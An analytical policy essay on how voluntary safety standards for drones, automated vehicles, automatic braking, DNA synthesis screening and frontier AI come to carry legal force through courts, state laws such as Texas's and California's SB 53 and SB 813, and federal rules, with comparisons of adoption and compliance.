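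Meeting a standard helps most against punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation if a company behaved recklessly. Georgia courts, for example, generally don't allow them against a company that followed the relevant regulations and industry standards. But in a 1994 case against General Motors, a Georgia appeals court accepted that they were possible because of evidence that the company had resisted a safer design to save money. Similarly, Tennessee's Supreme Court held in *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008) that a company may, in rare cases, have to pay punitive damages for consciously disregarding a serious risk, even if its practice was common in the industry.

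### A proposal for automated vehicles

Marchant wants courts to apply these principles to automated vehicles, which have no federal performance standards. He considers four private safety standards: ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a malfunction, UL 4600 on safety cases, IEEE 2846 on what a car should assume about other road users, and SAE J3237 (then unfinished) on measuring how well a car drives. Experts from vehicle manufacturers helped write them, but when Marchant published his article in July 2025, no maker of automated vehicles had publicly committed to following any of them.

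He proposes that courts admit such standards as evidence and give them weight, and that state legislatures pass laws confirming this, especially for punitive damages. Companies would then have a reason to adopt the standards, and juries would have a benchmark. Manufacturers particularly fear punitive damages because jurors tend to distrust unfamiliar technology and punish companies harshly when a product sold as safer hurts someone.

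The proposal would work better once some companies had committed to the standards. Marchant expects an injured person's lawyer to argue that the defendant's competitors followed them, but the lawyer can't say this if no competitor has committed. A company can also argue that a standard nobody has adopted isn't accepted practice. Each manufacturer therefore has some reason to wait. If one large company committed, the others would find it harder to argue that the standard isn't accepted practice, so adoption might be slow at first and then spread quickly.

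Juries would also have trouble telling whether a company had met the standards, because no independent body certified compliance with any of them when Marchant wrote. UL 4600 would be especially difficult. It specifies what a safety case should address but leaves the engineering to the company, so jurors might still have to judge whether the company's argument was sound. Marchant leaves open how courts should treat a manufacturer that follows only some of the standards. He chairs a group writing a standard on how organisations should govern AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but he openly acknowledges these difficulties.

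### State laws that reward following a framework

Some legislatures have tried to specify what a company gains by following a voluntary AI standard. The two they name most often are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, and ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares five states' laws. California has since passed another, SB 813. They differ a great deal in what they offer, and several are not yet in force:

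| Law | Role of outside standards | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Required for companies using covered AI systems, and a defence against the state | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | A defence | In force |
| California SB 53 | Large developers disclose how they use them | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers disclose how they handle them | Starts January 2027 |
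| Montana SB 212 | Companies using AI in critical infrastructure must consider them | In force |
| California SB 813 | An audit against one can be evidence in court | Starts January 2027 |

Colorado's law, the most ambitious, required companies that used covered AI systems to have a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or something similar. It also gave companies that followed such a framework a defence against the state attorney general. A working group removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, and Colorado later replaced the law on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The old version was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), and the narrower replacement applies from January 2027.

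Texas is therefore the only one of these states with such a defence in force. A company there can defend itself by showing that it complied with NIST's framework or another recognised one. But only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence protects a company from state penalties but not from a negligence suit by someone it has injured.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting companies from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices and send the attorney general a data sheet covering the system's training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. A company that only uses the system would just need a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

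California considered a similar bargain and then abandoned it. The first version of SB 813, in spring 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer a complete defence against suits over injuries and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. By May the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. An analysis for the California Legislature still called this a "shield against liability", though people who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness.

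Legislators later deleted the presumption, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In January 2026 the bill's opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

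Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) makes an audit against a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. It creates no liability solely for failing to meet such a standard. Courts already treat industry standards in much the same way, so the law may change little. It doesn't require any company to have an audit, and the state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for auditors. The text refers only to the fact that an audit took place, not to its result, so an injured person's lawyer could presumably use a critical audit against the company that paid for it.

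### Do AI companies' commitments already count in court?

Kierans and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and philosophers, argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. They think a court could use NIST's framework and the 2023 White House commitments to decide what a reasonable AI developer would do. Among other things, NIST suggests having a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Many developers did not appear to have one, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that many companies are probably already breaching a duty of care.

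The first part of this argument is sound, because a lawyer could show a jury the framework and the jury could take it into account, but the conclusion goes too far. NIST tells companies to apply the framework as best suits their needs, which makes it hard to treat each suggestion as a legal minimum. The tugboat case doesn't settle the matter, because the court weighed the cost of a specific precaution against a specific loss. The evidence about halting plans also dates from 2024, before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published their safety frameworks.

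Few if any court decisions test the argument. Fryc writes in the introduction that courts are "already using frameworks like NIST's AI RMF" to define reasonable care, but the negligence rulings cited in support involved a school district and a cruise line. Fryc cites one AI case, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but only to show that people are suing over AI as a defective product. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle the question, because it relies mainly on law other than negligence.

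Causation may be an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers after the model's developer skipped a test that an industry standard recommends. The hospital would have to show that the test would have revealed the model's hacking ability, that the developer would then have fixed the problem, and that the criminal would have failed without the model's help. If the first is 80% likely, the second 80% likely given the first, and the third 70% likely given the other two, the chance that skipping the test made the difference is about 45%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so the hospital could lose even if the developer was careless.

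California has made such cases slightly easier. AB 316, passed in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else, according to the text published by CalMatters. The hospital would still have to prove every step.

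It would also need evidence, most of which the developer holds. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts order companies to disclose documents about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the company could show otherwise. The EU abandoned the directive in 2025.

### Why companies may avoid precise standards

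If courts start to rely on AI standards, companies will have a reason to write them cautiously. A consortium might have to choose between two rules for testing models before release, one requiring 40 hours of testing for hacking ability and the other requiring "appropriate" testing. The first rule would better protect a company that tests for 50 hours, but it would give opponents in court evidence against a company that tests for 30. If the members need to agree, they may settle on the second rule. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive.

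A vague standard is bad for companies too, because it gives them little protection in court. Marchant expects courts to defer more to detailed standards that much of the industry helped to write. Companies confident of meeting a demanding standard may therefore prefer a precise one, especially if they worry about punitive damages.

Keeping records involves a similar trade-off. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. That should hold when the records show that the developer found a danger and dealt with it. But the punitive damages cases suggest that records can hurt a company that knew about a danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. A developer that keeps its risk findings private may therefore look worse in court than one that publishes them candidly, because publishing gives some warning.

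### Insurers and government customers

Insurers and customers can also press companies to follow a standard before an accident or a lawsuit. The clearest example is the nuclear industry, where a plant's rating from its peers affects its insurance premiums. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that well-documented governance can make insurance and financing easier to get. AI insurers might behave similarly, but the research doesn't show that they do.

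Governments can set conditions when they buy AI. California recently required companies that want state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). StateScoop doesn't mention a standard the companies must meet. The federal policy on synthetic DNA is much more specific, because it requires grant holders' suppliers to use screening systems that NIST has verified.

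## What predicted whether a standard was taken up?

Any industry standard can turn up in a lawsuit, so negligence law doesn't explain why the FAA used one ASTM drone standard within a few years and left seven others alone. Eight voluntary texts from the four fields differ enough to test some other explanations:

| Document | Signature | Conduct | Legal force by December 2026 | Years to first binding text |
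|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM's seven drone standards, 2014 | Nothing to sign | Unknown | None | None after 12 |
| Remote identification standard F3411, 2019 | Nothing to sign | Partly known: manufacturers declare compliance, but owners may not broadcast | High: a federal rule, with the companion text F3586 as a means of compliance | 1 to 2 |
| Vehicle consortium's best practices, from 2019 | High among members | Mostly unknown: one outside audit | None | None after 7 |
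| Automatic braking pledge, 2016 | High: 20 carmakers with over 99% of the market | High: all 20 met both targets | High but delayed: a stricter rule with a 2029 deadline | 8 |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Fairly high: most companies eventually agreed | Apparently high, but with few inspections | Partial: a condition of grants and some local law | 0 for grant holders, under 1 for Cambridge |
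| DNA screening protocol, 2009 | High: founders claimed 80% of capacity | Fairly high at large suppliers, uneven elsewhere | Partial: a condition of federal funding | 17 |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | High: 16 companies | Uneven: 53% of indicators, on published evidence | Partial: EU rules and three state laws | 2 |
| Seoul AI commitments, 2024 | High: 20 companies | Uneven: 12 frameworks by December 2025 | Partial: the same laws, without the promise not to deploy | 1 |

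The years run from a standard's publication until a government issued a binding text on the same subject, even if companies had more time to comply. For AI, the count ends in 2025, when the EU's duties for frontier developers began and California passed SB 53. For DNA screening, it ends with the November 2026 policy. Ending it with the White House framework of April 2024, which a change of president interrupted, would give 14 years instead of 17.

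Signatures predicted very little about whether a standard was taken up. Nearly every document that companies could sign attracted most of the leading ones, so signing can't explain why the results differ. The braking rule came eight years after carmakers with almost the whole market signed a pledge, while the remote identification rule came within two years of a standard that nobody had signed.

### A regulator needs a use for the standard

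Legal power alone is a poor predictor of whether a regulator will adopt a standard. NHTSA had authority over vehicle safety for decades before anyone built a driverless car. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) listed both voluntary options, such as self-assessments and ratings, and compulsory ones, such as reporting requirements and federal standards. The agency still has not set a standard for how automated cars drive, so there has been no federal rule for the consortium's best practices to support.

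A rule in progress helps more, but it isn't enough to ensure uptake either. The FAA was already writing a rule for small drones when ASTM published the seven standards in 2014. Frontier AI is a counterexample in the other direction, because California legislated even though no American agency had power over AI developers.

The same committee, F38, wrote both the 2014 drone standards and the remote identification standard, F3586, at the FAA's request, but the agency used only F3586. Three possible explanations for the difference remain: the remote identification rule required particular equipment, phones have to read every manufacturer's signal, and F38 wrote F3586 after the rule was final.

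A need for compatibility was neither necessary nor sufficient for a standard to be used. The broadcast and network methods in F3411 both need a common format, and F38 published both before the final rule, but the FAA required only broadcasting. The FAA also accepted dozens of ASTM methods for designing small aeroplanes, most of which have nothing to do with making one company's product work with another's.

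Federal rules required the results that both the broadcast method and the aeroplane standards described. Timing may also have mattered, because the FAA accepted F3586 and the aeroplane standards only once the relevant rules existed. A committee that waits for a rule's final text can match its standard closely to the rule, but manufacturers then have to wait longer for the standard.

This explanation is nearly circular, since it amounts to the claim that regulators use the standards they need. But it leads to a prediction that someone could have checked in advance. The FAA gave up its single rule for many kinds of drone flight in November 2013. Anyone who knew that and that the agency was starting with the least risky flights had reason to doubt that it would need seven standards, on subjects ranging from batteries to factory inspections.

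### Why did DNA screening wait so much longer than frontier AI?

The DNA screening protocol and the AI commitments also began in similar circumstances. In each case, a small group of leading companies made promises about a mostly hypothetical danger, and no American agency had been set up to regulate them. Yet DNA suppliers' practices took 17 years to become even a funding condition, while AI companies' frameworks became part of state law in about two years.

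Part of the gap comes from what lawmakers had to decide. California could require developers to publish and follow a safety framework without deciding how safe a model must be. To mandate DNA screening, lawmakers have to decide which sequences are dangerous and how well software must recognise them, and in 2010 scientists could not reliably tell from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous. The federal government could have required suppliers to publish and follow their own screening policies much earlier, but that would have left weak screening legal.

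The two waits therefore led to different kinds of rule. The 2026 DNA policy sets an external minimum standard, and NIST will test whether suppliers meet it. The American AI laws set no such minimum for a model's safety. If the wait is counted until there is a binding minimum with independent testing, it was 17 years for DNA screening and has not ended for American AI law.

Political attention probably explains much of the rest. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the recent momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for codified rules, and biosecurity incidents. There was much less pressure for a mandate in 2010. AI companies sell to the general public, while few people order synthetic genes, so legislators are likely to hear from more constituents about AI than about gene synthesis.

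The form of the policy also mattered. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that voluntary alignment with government goals "depends on political continuity". The first funding condition for DNA screening had the same weakness, because a new president could cancel the order behind it. The state AI laws had some protection because a president can't revoke a state statute that way. But even without the interruption, DNA suppliers would have waited about seven times as long as the AI companies that signed in 2023.

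### Did industry support or an accident bring a law?

Companies that already pay for safety often want their rivals to pay as well. DNA suppliers fit this pattern, as does Anthropic, which supported SB 53. But industry support has often failed to produce a rule. Drone companies wanted a federal rule from the start, but that didn't get the 2014 standards adopted. Owens (2025), the chief legal and policy officer of the self-driving company Nuro and a former acting head of NHTSA, argued in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that federal regulators should use their existing powers to bring automated vehicles fully into the national fleet. His argument hasn't led to a performance standard either.

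Braking is a counterexample in the other direction, because the carmakers' trade association challenged the 2024 rule in court after all the companies that signed the pledge had met its main target. Those companies had little to gain from binding one another to a stricter test. Industry support may therefore affect how demanding a law is more than whether it passes, although in Illinois the support of two leading developers may have helped an audit requirement survive.

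Accidents and alarming events were no more reliable as predictors of uptake. The smallpox order of 2006 and the synthesis of horsepox led to articles and meetings but no mandate. Cambridge legislated on recombinant DNA without an accident, because Harvard planned a new laboratory and residents could see where the risk would be. SB 53 came before the hack of Hugging Face. After the hack, a California state senator and the attorney general introduced a new bill to limit the speed of AI development, and six companies made new promises at the White House.

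That sequence suggests that an accident is more likely to produce new demands than to make an existing standard legally binding. The pre-emption model predicts the same thing, but the evidence is limited because most of these technologies have not yet had an accident on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island.

### What got companies to do what they promised?

The braking pledge has the best record of compliance. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers have met the second target, which covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Only five of them sell vehicles in the heavier category this target added. Stellantis was the last to finish, and it fitted automatic braking to every vehicle in that category it built in the year to August 2026.

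Precise promises seem to have helped. The carmakers agreed to a percentage, a track test and a date, so anyone could tell when a company was late. By contrast, Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found the wording so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do. They recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show completion, and that companies report publicly on each one, perhaps six months after signing.

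Labelling AI-generated images was an exception among the White House commitments. *Watermarking Without Standards* points out that rules on watermarks concern something measurable, so compliance can be tested. Companies did well on this promise, but precise wording may not be the reason, because they also needed a shared format for labels.

Precise standards were not always followed. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was very easy to check, yet eight of the 20 signatories had published no full framework ten months after the deadline. The recombinant DNA guidelines set out four grades of physical containment in detail, but some young researchers still made a point of not knowing the rules. It's also hard to compare precise promises with vague ones fairly, because when the wording doesn't settle what would break a promise, nobody can count the broken ones.

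Outside verification has a mixed record as well. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are running, argues that several kinds of assurance from AI companies would mean little without a trusted third party to certify them. That is a good reason to want a verifier, but carmakers met their pledge while attesting to their own results. Chemical companies had to get outside certification from 2005, but researchers found no clear improvement in emissions or accidents.

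The difference may be in what people could observe. A buyer can find out whether a car has automatic brakes, and the insurers' institute can crash-test one without asking the manufacturer. Auditors in the chemical industry, by contrast, checked procedures. Promises about visible results may need less formal verification than ones about internal processes. This would also explain why outsiders know so little about AI companies' security.

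Agreement is easier among a few similar firms. The nuclear utilities accepted tough inspections by their own organisation, and five DNA suppliers agreed on a strict protocol within months of rejecting a weaker one. The vehicle consortium is also a small group of companies in the same business, but its effect on their conduct is mostly unknown. AI developers are few but not very similar, and Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role.

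The most common reason companies followed a standard, and the least impressive, was probably that doing so took little money or effort. AI companies readily described what their models could do, and drug makers already worked under conditions much like those in the recombinant DNA guidelines. But cost doesn't explain every case. Writing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, yet several signatories didn't write one. Large DNA suppliers kept screening even as competitors charged less.

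A low cost can also mean that the promise changed little. Carmakers could meet the braking pledge with systems that barely worked at 25 mph. According to the insurers' institute, many current systems do much better, partly because it introduced harder tests. Since 2024 the tests have used higher speeds and included motorcycles and lorry trailers as well as cars. The institute is judging its own ratings here, but the pledge can't explain the improvements because it did not require them.

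### Good conduct did not bring legal force sooner

The factors that helped get companies to follow a standard were mostly different from those that helped make it legally binding. Carmakers had a visible result to deliver, a deadline and a technology they could afford, but none of these gave a regulator a reason to write a rule. In 2017 NHTSA used the companies' expected compliance as a reason to reject a rule.

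The other pledges and guidelines also suggest that companies may delay legislation when they keep their promises and give legislators an argument for it when they don't. Biologists and biotechnology companies appeared to follow the recombinant DNA guidelines, and Congress passed no statute. Large DNA suppliers mostly screened their orders and waited 17 years for legislation. AI companies had the least consistent record, and when California's legislators made reporting compulsory, they cited gaps in what developers had reported.

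But the pattern comes from a handful of cases, and each has another plausible explanation. Congress lost interest in recombinant DNA when scientists lowered their estimates of the risk. California might have regulated AI even if every developer had kept its promises. Remote identification doesn't fit the pattern, because the FAA would have needed a way to identify drones however well their owners behaved.

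### What larger surveys have found

Several researchers have looked at far more programmes, but in less detail. The RSPB, a British conservation charity, assessed 161 voluntary schemes across many industries and countries in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). It scored each scheme as low, medium or high on participation, on achieving its targets, and on how ambitious those targets were.

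The charity gives an example of why all three matter. Suppose the government wants an industry to cut a pollutant by 20%. Half the firms join a scheme with the same target, and 80% of those firms meet it. If all the firms are the same size and no other firm cuts its pollution, the industry's pollution falls by 0.5 × 0.8 × 20%, or 8%. A report that counted only the members would show a cut of 16%.

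The RSPB found that 82% of the schemes did poorly on at least one of the three measures. The most common failure was low ambition (78% of the schemes scored on it), followed by missed targets (64%) and low participation (57%). Schemes did better if they operated under a credible threat of regulation or alongside other policies such as taxes. Of these, 34% scored at least medium on every measure the RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of the others.

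That gap supports the idea that pressure from government improves voluntary schemes, but the 8% group includes schemes for which the RSPB had no information about threats or other policies. The RSPB could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures, sometimes relied on the industry's own reports, and usually couldn't tell whether a scheme had caused the changes the charity recorded. It also campaigns for environmental regulation, so it had an interest in the result, although academics reviewed a draft.

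The braking pledge could also score badly under the RSPB's method, which rates participation, ambition and meeting targets as 0 (low) or 1 (high), then multiplies the three scores. The pledge would get 1 for participation and 1 for meeting its targets. If a scorer decided that a 12 mph test was unambitious, the pledge would get 0 for ambition and therefore 0 overall, even though cars with automatic braking have far fewer front-to-rear crashes. The charity also calculated the average of the three scores, which for the pledge would be 0.67.

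Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 examples from 2001 to 2019 of AI "soft law", meaning programmes that create expectations governments can't directly enforce. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, only about 30% of them (roughly 190) publicly mention some way of enforcing or implementing the programme. The figure counts mentions, so it could include a company that announced an ethics committee that never met.

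Most of the 634 were too general to enforce. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same database, classes 79% as principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 60 were standards, and 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. The collection ends in 2019, before any of the frontier AI commitments, and it records only what was published, so it can't show which programmes lasted.

Two papers from the team behind the database link the success of soft law to incentives. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) describes dependence on people's incentives as soft law's most cited weakness. *Soft law 2.0* lists incentives that have worked elsewhere. One is the wish to avoid stricter law, which led video game publishers to create their own age ratings. Another is making compliance a condition of something people need, such as insurance or a grant.

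Stem cell research is an example of the last method. Leading journals won't publish a stem cell study unless the researchers show that they followed agreed standards, according to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. The journals have no legal power, but a scientist's career depends on them. The NIH had similar influence over biologists who wanted grants. The presence of such a gatekeeper may predict conduct better than the wording of a standard does, but gatekeepers can't influence people who don't need what they offer. A biotechnology company with private money could ignore the NIH, and a company that keeps its research secret can ignore the journals.

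Pearl's *Cooperative Control* draws lessons for automated vehicles from self-regulation by American amusement parks and health professions. It argues that careful government oversight and consumer pressure can reduce the conflict of interest when an industry regulates itself. Consumer pressure should work better for a safety feature that buyers can see than for DNA screening, which most customers have no reason to pay for.

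Maheshwary and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared case studies to find out which criteria and circumstances lead an agency to choose a voluntary standard over a rule. They found that the two lie on a continuum and suggested that a "cooperative mixed-model" used by other agencies might suit automated vehicles. What leads an agency to choose a voluntary standard may not be what makes the standard work. For example, NHTSA chose voluntary self-assessments for driverless cars, and companies could comply by writing very little.

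Commentators also disagree about what a voluntary programme should be compared with. The RSPB considers voluntary schemes unsuitable for serious risks that are irreversible or poorly understood, which would seem to rule them out for engineered pathogens and the most capable AI models. Thierer argues that soft law has to be judged against the realistic alternative, which may be no governance at all. Both arguments have merit for DNA screening. Voluntary screening was clearly better than none in 2010, but not necessarily better than the mandate an advisory board had recommended four years earlier.

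### The limits of comparing eight documents

Seven possible predictors, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. Eight documents can cover at most eight of those combinations, so several explanations will always fit. The documents also aren't fully independent, because one committee wrote both sets of drone standards and many of the same companies made the White House and Seoul commitments.

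Forgotten documents are a bigger problem because they can make adoption look more common than it was. Suppose companies wrote 100 safety standards and ten became law. If historians know about all ten but only five of the other 90, two-thirds of the standards they study will have become law, although the true rate was one in ten. The 2014 drone standards are unusual because there is a clear record that they were ignored. A researcher could reduce this bias by starting with a complete list, such as the 60 standards in the Arizona State database, and finding out what happened to each one.

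Some standards exist because people already expected a rule. F38 published F3411 early because the FAA had asked for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that the EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into specific duties, and that industry has a large part in writing them. The Act came before the EU's Code of Practice for frontier models, so the Code didn't prompt the legislation, even though the duties it covers applied about a month after it came out. The same problem affects the explanation that a rule in progress leads to adoption, since a planned rule can be the reason for both the standard and its adoption.

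The vehicle consortium's practices are only seven years old, which may also make them look less successful than they are. At that age, neither the braking pledge nor the DNA screening protocol had led to a binding federal text. Federal standards for electric vehicles took nearly 20 years to develop, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*. In 1991, NHTSA first asked what rules might be needed, and it didn't propose one until 1998.
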